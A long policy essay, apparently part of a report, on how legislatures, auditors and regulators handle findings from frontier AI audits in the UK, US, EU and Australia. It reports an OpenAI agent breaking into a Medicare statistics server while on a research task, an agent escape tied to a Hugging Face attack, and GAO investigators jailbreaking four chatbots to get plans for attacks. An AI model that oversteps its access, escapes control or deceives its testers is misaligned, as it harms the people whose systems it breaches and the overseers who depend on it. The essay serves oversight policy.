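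AISI's warning moved fast because the Prime Minister wanted it to. He was announcing a Cabinet committee on AI and a plan for an international agreement, and the warning supported both. The passages he read were about the whole field, so they embarrassed no particular company. If AISI had written that his own policy was failing, or that a named model was too dangerous to sell, he could have kept the letter to himself. Someone could have asked for it under the Freedom of Information Act, but the Act has exemptions for policy advice, national security and commercial interests, and a dispute over them can last for months.

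### Publication and the fight over the text

AISI also publishes its own work. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes a report that aggregates results from two years of evaluations of more than 30 models to show broad trends. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists better public understanding as one reason for publishing the report. DIGIT reports that AISI found early signs of abilities linked to autonomy, but only in controlled experiments.

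Aggregated results can help an MP question a minister about a trend, but they are little help in questioning one company about one model. AISI has some reason to prefer them. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through its tests before release. But an institute that relies on developers' goodwill for access would hesitate to name the company with the most vulnerabilities. This reason is inferred from AISI's incentives, and the institute may have others, such as not telling attackers which model to try.

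Legislators sometimes learn from a newspaper which developer is involved. After the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld a model from AISI, the Liberal Democrat leader, Sir Ed Davey, raised it at Prime Minister's Questions. In the reply quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, Prime Minister Burnham spoke about AI's dangers and benefits in general and did not say whether the report was true. A leak can prompt a question in Parliament, but a Prime Minister can reply briefly without answering it.

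Private evaluators find it harder to publish because they usually work under contract. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. On 13 October, Reuters cited two unnamed people familiar with the talks who said that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October. One person said that Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators seemed to have shifted by 8 October.

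Both companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and choice of what to publish, but that it kept the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms while they got to know each other. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve full reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

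Anthropic's distinction is odd from a legislator's point of view. A new firm has the least history with the company and probably the most need to show its independence, yet Anthropic can veto its report. OpenAI's rule is better because readers would at least know that something important was missing, but OpenAI still decides what counts as confidential. Goyal and colleagues note that in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information. That would cover nearly everything the investigators went there to learn, although their published report included much of it.

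The companies have reason to worry about leaks. An evaluator who spends months inside Anthropic may see training methods that OpenAI would want. Reuters' sources said one idea was to bar evaluators embedded in one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect the secrets but leave an evaluation team dependent on a single developer and unable to compare that developer's practices with a competitor's.

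An audit finding can itself be a company secret. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information evaluators need to judge a model's risk can overlap with what companies regard as crucial intellectual property. If a new training method caused a model to deceive its testers, the auditors can't fully explain the danger without describing the method.

The Financial Express opinion article *Question mark over AI giants' audits* proposes a way to settle disputes over what to withhold from a published audit. Companies could correct errors and point out security risks. An independent reviewer with security expertise would then decide what to withhold, and the published version would record the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and any serious disagreement. The proposal mainly covers information that could cause harm, so trade secrets would need a separate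 rule. A reasonable one would let a company withhold how it does something but not what the auditors concluded about it.

### Four ways to handle the secret parts

Auditors can share some of their findings with a legislature without sharing all of them. Larkfield's auditors know how they broke the safeguards, which would help attackers, and they have seen log entries that would help competitors. They could divide up the material in several ways.

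| Form | What it would contain | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary | The safeguards lasted 130 hours; Larkfield knew of a flaw that it had denied | Anyone willing to trust the auditors about the details |
| Confidential annex | The method of attack and the log entries | Committee members and any advisers allowed to read it |
| Closed briefing | Much the same facts, with a chance to ask questions | Only the people in the room, often without papers to take away |
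| Redacted committee report | The members' own conclusions, with the dangerous passages removed | Anyone, and they can see that something is missing |

The quality of a summary depends on who writes it, and disputes over its wording can delay it for a long time. In December 2012 the US Senate's intelligence committee approved a report of more than 6,000 pages on the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects. The full report is still secret, but the committee released a redacted summary of about 500 pages two years later, after a long dispute with the CIA and the White House over what to remove.

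The GAO often produces a complete version of a sensitive report for Congress and a shorter one for the public. This works like an annex, with the advantage that some members can compare the two and tell colleagues whether the public version is fair, though they can't explain why. A company or agency that knows somebody will make the comparison has less reason to use a security label to hide an embarrassing fact.

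Closed briefings put members in an awkward position, because they may learn things they cannot tell the public. At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the National Security Agency collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said that it did not, at least not wittingly. Wyden knew from secret briefings that this was wrong, but he could not lawfully tell the public why. The public found out in June from documents leaked by Edward Snowden.

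A redacted report lets committee members state their own conclusions, if the government lets them publish in time. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the intelligence agencies, marks its deletions with asterisks. It sent its report on Russian interference to the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, in October 2019, but he did not clear it before the December election. The report came out the following July, after Parliament had appointed a new committee. Canada limits such delays by requiring its Prime Minister to lay reports from its committee of parliamentarians before Parliament within 30 sitting days. The Prime Minister can order deletions, but the published version must indicate their extent and the reasons for them.

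For an AI audit, a public summary and an annex would probably give legislators most of the information they need, and members who have read the annex could question the auditors in a closed briefing. Some of the secrecy could also be temporary. Once Larkfield has repaired the flaw and customers have stopped using the old version, the method of attack is much less dangerous, and the auditors could publish it. A trade secret may stay valuable for years, but disclosing it would mostly harm the company, and a committee might reasonably decide that the public's need to know about a serious risk outweighs that harm.

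### Advisers who can read the findings

Confidential audit findings are not much use to a legislator who can't understand them. In July 2003, Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate's intelligence committee, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney after a briefing on a secret surveillance programme. Rockefeller said he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and felt unable to evaluate what he had heard because the rules stopped him from consulting staff. An MP given a confidential annex on a frontier model would be in much the same situation unless someone with technical expertise could read it with her.

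Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to do this sort of work. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw it. By the time it closed, the OTA had roughly 140 permanent staff and a budget of about $22 million a year, more than twice what the American AI testing center gets today, even before adjusting for inflation. It produced around 750 studies on subjects from acid rain to missile defence. For each major study, it gathered outside experts and people with competing interests, and it normally set out options and their likely consequences without recommending one.

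The new Republican majority stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. It had promised to cut Congress's own spending, and critics said the office was slow and duplicated work done elsewhere. Some Republicans also remembered its sceptical studies of President Reagan's missile defence programme. Others in the party fought to save it, so the closure wasn't purely partisan. The complaint about speed had some merit, since a major study could take well over a year and members often had to vote sooner.

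Congress never repealed the law that created the Office of Technology Assessment and could revive the office by funding it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) set up a dedicated science and technology team in 2019. That team has the GAO's access to government records and its practice of following up on recommendations, but it works inside an audit office with many other duties.

Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) has always been much smaller. It began in 1989 with private donations, and Parliament later took over the funding and made the office permanent in 2001. A board of MPs, peers and scientists oversees it. POST is best known for its briefings of about four pages, which outside experts review before publication. A briefing of that length is enough to explain to a member what an AI evaluation is, but too short to work through an auditor's evidence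 about a particular model.

Parliament's libraries also report technical findings to members. A House of Lords Library briefing cites AISI's published finding that some of the capabilities a model would need to evade human control are improving. It adds that nobody knows how quickly they may advance or whether AI systems would use them, and that experts disagree about when, if ever, this will become a significant risk. A peer who read the finding without these caveats might be more alarmed than the testers were. But the librarians had only AISI's published work, so they can't explain to members what AISI left out.

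Advisers for AI oversight would need permission to read confidential annexes, enough experience to notice what was missing, and some protection from members who disliked their advice. They would not need to repeat the auditors' tests, and a handful of them could do a lot. For example, if a minister told a committee that Larkfield's safeguards had blocked all 300 attempts to get round them, an adviser could suggest asking how many different methods the auditors had tried.

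## How laws and bills assign the functions

The law that orders an audit partly determines whether a legislature learns what the audit found. By December 2026, three American states had passed laws on frontier developers, and members of Congress had introduced a federal bill. Since August, the European Commission had been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of the most powerful models.

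California was the first state to act, with its Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect in an amended form on 1 January 2027. Illinois became the third when its governor signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one template, to which Illinois added a mandatory audit.

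On 9 September 2026 California's governor signed two more laws, about the auditors themselves. SB 813 lets the state designate skilled auditors as independent verification organisations (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register (summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026).

The federal bill is H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with four colleagues. The House referred it to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of early September. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends.

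| Law or bill | Who sets the standard | Who audits | Who approves the auditor | Who receives the report | Who can stop a model because of its risk | What the legislature receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer, in its published framework | A third party the developer hires each year from 2028 | Nobody | The developer, then the state and the public in redacted form | Nobody | A yearly report from 2029, with incidents anonymised |
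| California SB 53, SB 813 and AB 1405 | The developer | Nobody has to | A state agency, if a developer chooses to have an audit | The developer | Nobody | A yearly incident summary, and designated auditors' reports on their methods |
| New York RAISE Act | The developer | Nobody has to | No scheme | A state office receives incident reports, but no audits | Nobody | A yearly report from the state office |
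| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The Commerce Department sets minimum rules, and verifiers judge whether safeguards are adequate | A licensed verifier for the largest developers | An Under Secretary of Commerce | The Under Secretary and the developer, at the same time | The Secretary of Commerce | Notice of emergency orders within three days, and yearly reports on incidents and verifiers |
| EU AI Act | The Act and a code of practice, though developers set their own risk limits | The Commission's AI Office, or experts it appoints | The Commission | The AI Office | The Commission, within the EU market | Periodic reviews, and a chance to reject new thresholds |

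All the designs cover only developers whose models took an enormous amount of computing power to train. The American texts set the cutoff at 10²⁶ operations, while the European one presumes that a model qualifies at 10²⁵. In every design, the company writes the first draft of its own safety rules. The designs differ most in what an auditor may judge and what an official can do about a bad result.

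### What the auditor compares the company with

SB 315 requires any frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. The Illinois General Assembly listed ten subjects that the framework must cover, including the company's risk thresholds, cybersecurity and internal use of models, but did not set the thresholds. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with these duties, which include following its own framework.

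Suppose Larkfield promises in its framework that its safeguards will withstand 100 hours of testing. If the auditors break through them after 130 hours, Larkfield has kept its promise. If it had promised 200 hours, it would have broken its promise, and the Attorney General could sue for a penalty of up to $1 million. The law therefore gives a cautious company lawyer a reason to promise less. Publication partly offsets this, because customers and journalists can compare frameworks, and a company that makes a material change must publish a justification within 30 days.

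The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. The auditor must check compliance with this rule too, and could find that Larkfield broke it by claiming to know of no way around its safeguards, even if the safeguards met the framework.

Legislators have settled part of the policy question by defining the harm. In Illinois, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain kinds of conduct, such as expert-level help with a weapon or escape from the developer's control. The casualty threshold is much lower than the thousands of deaths or grave injuries in OpenAI's 2025 framework. But the Illinois Act sets no probability of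 such an incident above which a company must hold a model back. New York's legislature came closer to setting a limit in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that barred the release of a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended Act does not include that ban.

The FRONTIER Act would create two kinds of audit. A developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and has revenue above $50 million would need a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. A developer that has spent at least $10 billion and has revenue above $5 billion would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its framework and safeguards are adequate.

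The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that ensure a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the size and probability of each. A verifier applying that definition to Larkfield would have to weigh thousands of repaired software flaws against a small chance of a disaster at a hospital. Congress would be delegating this value judgement to a private firm. The British business committee wants to leave such judgements with ministers.

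The Under Secretary could take back much of the judgement left to verifiers. He would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements, and he would have to approve each verifier's benchmarks and methods before licensing it. If his rules set a limit on expected harm, verifiers could measure models against it. But if the rules only repeated the definition, two verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about Larkfield's model without either making a mistake.

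Supporters like the bill's flexibility. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises it for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for independent verification of AI, wants verifiers to compete and improve their methods. They are right that Congress couldn't keep a list of tests up to date. But a developer that chooses its own verifier may prefer the one that estimates its product's benefits most generously, so competition could also make verifiers' judgements more lenient.

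The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate the models, reduce their risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice sets out how to comply. Developers that sign it define in advance how much systemic risk they will accept, so the company makes the first judgement. But the European Commission can demand further safeguards if its own evaluation gives it serious and substantiated concern.

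### Approving the auditor

The Illinois Act requires an auditor to have demonstrated competence and experience working with specialists in frontier safety. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. But no official approves auditors or repeats their work, and the Act has no rule on rotation, so a developer could find the most lenient firm and hire it every year. Auditors must describe their methods and any conflicts of interest, which would let an informed reader recognise a poor audit.

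California chose to regulate AI auditors without requiring developers to hire them. From 2029, AB 1405 will prohibit unregistered people from offering or conducting the AI audits it covers. The state's Government Operations Agency will be able to investigate registered auditors, remove them from the register and refer them to the Attorney General. Qualified accountants can instead answer to the board that already licenses them.

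An auditor may not negotiate for a job with a client during the audit. An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from working for a client in the 12 months after an audit, according to CalMatters. Without that cooling-off period, an auditor can seek a job with the client as soon as she has signed the report.

SB 813 gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating verification organisations, which must show expertise and independence. The law expressly makes using one voluntary for developers. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes an earlier version that would have given developers of certified models a presumption of reasonable care if someone sued them, and another that would have created a state commission to write auditing standards. Under the final law, an audit is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit. Without the presumption, developers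 lost a strong reason to volunteer for audits, though it would also have made it harder for injured people to win a case against a certified company.

The Illinois and California laws might work well together if developers used auditors from California's list for the audits that Illinois requires, but the Illinois law doesn't oblige them to.

The FRONTIER Act would require verification and license the verifiers. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. This would give verifiers a good reason to report faults, as the accuracy bonus did in Gujarat. The threat of revocation would work more slowly than the bonus, however, because somebody would have to discover the failure first, and a lenient verifier could collect fees for years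 before that happened.

The threat of revocation matters more because the bill protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and a verifier that followed the rules would have a complete defence. The Government Accountability Office would report to Congress every year on how many verifiers existed, whether they could meet demand and how independent of the industry they were.

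Europe relies less on auditors that the developer chooses. The AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. The Commission also selects members of a scientific panel for their expertise and independence. The panel can send the office a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model. It can't order anything, but the alert gives outside scientists a formal way to prompt an investigation.

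### Who reads the findings first

In Illinois, the auditor delivers the report to the developer. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The developer may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify its redactions. State officials can request access to the report, but the developer may redact that copy too, so they could learn no more about the developer than the public does.

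Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer could redact the public version, but the Under Secretary could read the original and review any redaction that he or a participating attorney general thought excessive. If a verifier learned that an earlier favourable conclusion no longer held, it would have seven days to say so.

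Developers must separately report critical safety incidents to Illinois within 72 hours, but a loss of control counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives has no such requirement. An escape like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack might therefore be reportable under the federal bill but probably not in Illinois. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", so a developer could still argue that its agents had merely misbehaved in a test.

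### Who can stop a model

None of the state laws lets an official stop a model because it is too dangerous. Illinois prohibits large developers from operating a model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but the statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details. A company meets the requirement by filing it on time and paying the fee. If the company then violates its own framework, the maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of the smallest annual revenue that brings a company under the audit rule. For later violations, the maximum is $3 million each.

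The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce the power to restrict a model's development, release or internal use. If a verifier concluded that inadequate safeguards posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary, but could issue a provisional order of up to 45 days without the Under Secretary's agreement. The developer could request a hearing, which the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days, and the Secretary could then issue a final order for 90 days at a time. Violating an order could bring penalties of up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could face up to ten years in prison.

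The bill covers the gap between an audit and a decision much better than the state laws do, but it also concentrates the decision in one political appointee, the Secretary. The Secretary's orders would be the only way for any part of the federal government, including the President, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect developers from improvised orders, but if the Secretary wrongly decided to do nothing, nobody else in the government could step in on that ground.

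Most faults that auditors find will not threaten imminent catastrophe. For these faults, the verifier would recommend corrections, and the developer would have 14 days to say what it had done or intended to do. The bill lets the Under Secretary decide by regulation when a correction becomes compulsory. Until he did, Larkfield could in theory reply every six months that it was considering the recommended corrections.

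The European Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw it from the EU market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission doesn't have to show that a catastrophe is imminent before using these powers, but it can't stop a company from training the same model in California and selling it outside the EU.

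### What legislators receive

From January 2029, the Illinois agency must send the General Assembly a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents and any changes it recommends to the law. The agency or the Attorney General may also pass on individual incident reports. Legislators can read the published audits, as the public can, and summon a company if the findings concern them, but the Act does not give them access to the redacted passages.

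California's legislators will receive a similar summary of incidents. Under SB 813, they will also get yearly reports from designated verification organisations describing their methods and any changes in their governance or funding that bear on their independence. The reports need not include what the organisations found at any company, but they would help a committee examine the auditors themselves. For example, the committee could learn that one developer's investors had begun to fund a verifier.

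Under the FRONTIER Act, four congressional committees would receive a copy of any emergency order within three days, along with the Secretary's reasons, any technical assessment and, if necessary, a classified annex. They would also receive a report at least twice a year on how the Secretary had used the power to issue these orders.

The bill does not expressly require the Secretary to tell Congress about a referral he decided not to act on. A verifier could warn him that a model might contribute to many deaths, and the committees might hear nothing because no order followed. Congress could fix this by asking for the number of referrals and orders, with a short explanation of each refusal to act. Members would probably learn more from the refusals than from the orders, since it would be hard to keep a model's shutdown secret.

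Congress would also have little say over the Under Secretary, who would write the rules. The Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote, although committees could still summon both officials and control their budgets.

The European Parliament can block a change in the computing threshold by objecting to it. The Commission must report on how well the AI Office functions by August 2028 and review the whole Act by August 2029. Members of Parliament can question commissioners, but the Act gives them no right to see the AI Office's evaluation of a particular model. Their strongest sanction is to dismiss the entire Commission by a two-thirds vote, which is too drastic for a dispute about one company's safeguards.

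### State and federal rules

The Illinois law would let a developer comply by following a federal law with equivalent or stricter rules on incidents and audits. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and incident reporting. The Act would probably displace the main provisions of all three state laws, though lawyers could argue about whether "new" includes duties a state had already imposed.

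Developers would have one set of rules instead of what Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call an emerging patchwork. State attorneys general could still receive reports and sue under the federal law, but state legislatures could no longer require more than Congress does. Illinois could require audits only because it was free to go beyond California and New York. The sponsors may also struggle to pass this part of the bill. The conservative Republican Chip Roy called federal preemption a "non-starter" when a draft circulated in June, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

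### Promises without a law

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The President said he would name someone to supervise the accord. Nobody can enforce it in court, so a signatory could dismiss its auditor after a bad report without breaking any law, though doing so would embarrass the company.

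Anthropic and OpenAI have also committed to letting outside evaluators work inside their companies, an arrangement that Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed in September. These embedded evaluators may see more than an auditor in Illinois, whose client can confine her to its premises and forbid her to take notes. But the Illinois law would protect the auditor in one respect, because it requires the developer to have an audit every year, whereas an embedded evaluator can stay only as long as the company allows.

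Legislators can also learn from voluntary schemes what to require. If Apollo's check on OpenAI's internal use of its models works well, a law could require every developer, including Meta, to give auditors access to the same kinds of records that OpenAI offered voluntarily.

The leading developers disagree about compulsory audits. OpenAI's proposed federal law would require them but leave the final decision on release to the developer. The company has also endorsed the states' shared template as the basis for a national standard, a strategy it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Anthropic backed California's SB 53 in 2025 and, unlike Google DeepMind and Meta, told MPs in October 2026 that safety rules should be compulsory.

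Companies have commercial reasons to support an audit law. A single national rule costs less to follow than several state rules, and a $1 million audit is a small expense for OpenAI. Their support may still be sincere, but legislators should look closely at which parts of a law the companies want to leave out, because the power to stop a release would cost them far more than an audit.

### The British and Australian proposals

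Britain has no comparable statute. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants a regulator separate from AISI, a legal right to examine models, independent checks on safety claims and a power to halt deployment.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights also wants a new regulator, but for a broader job. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), deals with harms such as sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners and facial recognition in public places. The committee found that several regulators each deal with some of these harms but no single body coordinates their work. It also complained that developers can pass liability to the businesses that use their systems, and it wants whoever is best able to prevent a harm to be responsible for it.

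A single statutory body could do both committees' work, but it would need some experts who understand how a model might help someone make a pathogen and others who understand how a hiring system might discriminate. It would give an injured person one place to complain. It would also receive far more complaints about hiring systems than about pathogens, so its managers might assign most of their staff to hiring systems. A separate frontier regulator could concentrate on rare, severe risks, but someone would then have to decide which body dealt with a chatbot that caused both kinds of harm.

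Ministers have not committed themselves to either design, and the Prime Minister's four guardrails of 30 November do not include a new regulator.

Australia's government has gone further by announcing compulsory evaluation and incident reporting, but it did so before introducing its promised bill. The bill will have to establish which officials approve evaluators and whether anyone can stop a release.

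### Whether to put a regulator in between

The main argument for a regulator is that neither auditors nor legislators can act on a finding. In the Larkfield story, only the regulator could delay the release. Without her, the auditors could have published a critical report and a select committee could have held a hearing while Larkfield sold the model. Legislatures can pass a law in response, but not as fast as companies release models.

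A regulator would also see the audits of every developer. An auditor embedded at Larkfield may not know that a competitor solved the same problem a year ago, but a regulator who reads both reports can ask why Larkfield has not. A committee could also hold the head of the regulator responsible. She would have to explain why she allowed a model's release, and she could not reply, as AISI's director did in October, that her organisation had no power to stop it.

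A regulator is another body that can withhold findings from the legislature, as the Financial Conduct Authority did with its report on RBS. Parliament could reduce this risk by requiring the regulator to give a committee confidential access to audit reports within a fixed time, including reports that led to no action. None of the American or European texts contains such a duty.

The regulator might also become too close to the few companies it supervised, since it would compete with them for the same small pool of experts. The FAA deferred to Boeing even though it could recruit from a much larger industry.

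The British plan also has a difficulty of its own, because it would separate the people who test models from the people who enforce the rules. The regulator would depend on AISI's evidence and would have little to act on if AISI withheld it. But companies might stop volunteering information if they expected AISI to pass everything to an enforcer. This is a strong objection to creating a regulator while leaving AISI's access voluntary. A legal right of access, which the business committee also wants, would make AISI much less dependent on the companies' goodwill.

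A minister could make the decisions instead, much as the Secretary of Commerce would under the FRONTIER Act. It would then be clear whom to blame, and a minister has a better claim than an appointed regulator to decide what risk the public should bear. But a minister who has just persuaded OpenAI to build a data centre in her country would be reluctant to suspend the company's newest model. A regulator with a fixed term would be freer to do so. The business committee's plan is meant to keep both advantages by having ministers set the acceptable level of risk and the regulator apply that limit to each company.

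Under the Illinois approach, the government orders audits, publishes them and leaves enforcement to the Attorney General, without building a specialist regulator. This is cheap, could start sooner than a new agency, and may be enough for faults that a company can repair after an embarrassing report. It would protect poorly against a model that could do serious damage in its first week on sale, because a lawsuit would begin only after the release.

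## What the division leaves uncovered

An unreleased model can do damage. In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI model that the company was using only internally broke into an Australian government website. A pre-release test would not have covered the model, because OpenAI never meant to release it. The Australian Parliament later obtained many of the emails and text messages officials had sent, so there is an unusually full record of who knew what and when.

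### The Medicare breach

The agency Services Australia runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and publishes Medicare statistics online. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI trains its models to answer detailed research questions from published figures, and one such task was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria.

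Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a chronology based on the officials' messages. On 18 June in the United States (19 June in Australia), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to make the Medicare statistics server carry out instructions sent through the public page, without an account or password. It read internal files and wrote to the server. Nobody noticed at the time, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records.

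After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI began searching its earlier training and evaluation runs for other victims. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the company discovered the Medicare breach on 11 August. Sam Altman did not mention the breach when he met Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, in early September. OpenAI's Jason Kwon later testified that Altman hadn't known about it, although others in the company had, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*.

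On 10 September OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and read the message on 11 September. On 15 September they confirmed the flaw and told the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber security. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's own AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI had offered a briefing, but Services Australia did not contact the company for details until 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September, and a parliamentary committee questioned Kwon on 6 October.

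| Date | Who knew | Who had a duty to tell | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 June | Nobody | Nobody | OpenAI or Services Australia, if either had noticed |
| 11 August | Some OpenAI staff | Nobody outside OpenAI could demand a report, and the company treated notice as its own choice | OpenAI |
| 10–15 September | OpenAI, then Services Australia's security staff | Officials, who answer to ministers | Services Australia, by repairing the site |
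| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security officials | Ministers, who answer to Parliament | Ministers, by ordering a review, though Australia had no AI regulator to penalise OpenAI |
| 24 September | The public | Ministers and OpenAI, once people began asking | Ministers and Parliament |
| 6 October | The committee | Kwon, who had to answer truthfully | The committee, by questioning and recommending |

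Australians learned of the breach 98 days after it happened. OpenAI didn't know about it for the first 54 days, then knew for 30 days before telling Australia. The Australian government took another 14 days to tell the public. Albanese was right to complain about the company's delay, but more than half of the wait came before OpenAI knew about the breach.

### Whether an audit or a committee would have found it sooner

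An annual audit probably would not have found the right run in those first 54 days. An audit visit on a random day of the year would have had about a 15% chance of falling within that period, and the auditors would still have had to choose that run to examine. OpenAI told the Australian government's staff that it had searched billions of runs. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models look through about 50 petabytes of data. Brundage and colleagues expect an entire basic audit to cost roughly as much as one day of that search.

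Auditors would have had a better chance after 11 August, because they could then have asked for a list of the incidents under investigation. An audit might have shortened OpenAI's silence, though an annual one was unlikely to fall in that month.

No committee would have known to ask about a Medicare website, but a general question could have worked. Senator Hawley asked one on 9 September, about all the outside systems that OpenAI's agents had compromised. OpenAI's email reached Services Australia at 2.42 the next morning, when it was still 9 September in Washington. That may be a coincidence, and Hawley's deadline was not until 1 October, a week after Albanese's announcement. The same question in mid-August, with a short deadline, might have brought the disclosure forward by a few weeks.

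OpenAI found the breach through its own search, which it began only after the Hugging Face attack. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not written to Services Australia.

A public auditor had, however, already warned about the Australian side. CyberMaterial describes an earlier audit that found Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective". Australia's public audit office, ANAO, says the agency agreed to ten recommendations. Carrying them out might not have exposed the agent, but with better incident management the agency might have taken less than five days to act on an email about a break-in.

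### Findings that bind nobody

In spring 2026, investigators from the GAO, the US Congress's auditor, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They randomly assigned two services to a bomb plot and the other two to an attack on the electrical grid. They got past the safeguards on each service and obtained usable information in less than 12 hours, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. The GAO judged the resulting plans largely viable. In response, the companies described their work on safeguards. The GAO can only make recommendations, so it could not require them to do more.

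The obvious remedy is a regulator that must respond to serious findings within a fixed time and can suspend a model in an emergency. Australia has announced part of this. Its planned regulator could penalise companies that breach security duties, refuse independent checks or fail to notify the government rapidly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Australia's AI Safety Institute would assess the models. When the government proposed the institute in December 2025, IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* described it as an advisory body with A$30 million and no statutory powers. The regulator's penalties would therefore make the institute's findings harder for companies to ignore, though penalties usually come after the harm has occurred.

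GAO's results suggest why a regulator should be careful. GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests included too few trials for statistical significance, captured only one point in time, and could not be used to compare the services. If results like these were enough to suspend ChatGPT, a great many people would lose a useful service because of a few days' testing. A regulator could instead respond to weaker findings by demanding an explanation or a second test, and reserve suspension orders for severe dangers, with a short expiry date and published reasons. Such an order would not have helped Medicare, because the agent had finished weeks before anyone knew about it.

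### Audits that take longer than the models last

According to the research organisation Epoch AI, models spend a median of about seven weeks at the top of its capability index. An annual audit cycle is more than seven times as long. The GAO tested its four services in spring, completed its report on 16 October and published it on 18 November, so the findings may describe models that their developers have since replaced. Even Australia's "rapid review" of the Medicare breach took nearly seven weeks from Albanese's announcement to the release of its recommendations. The government plans to introduce the resulting legislation in 2027, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

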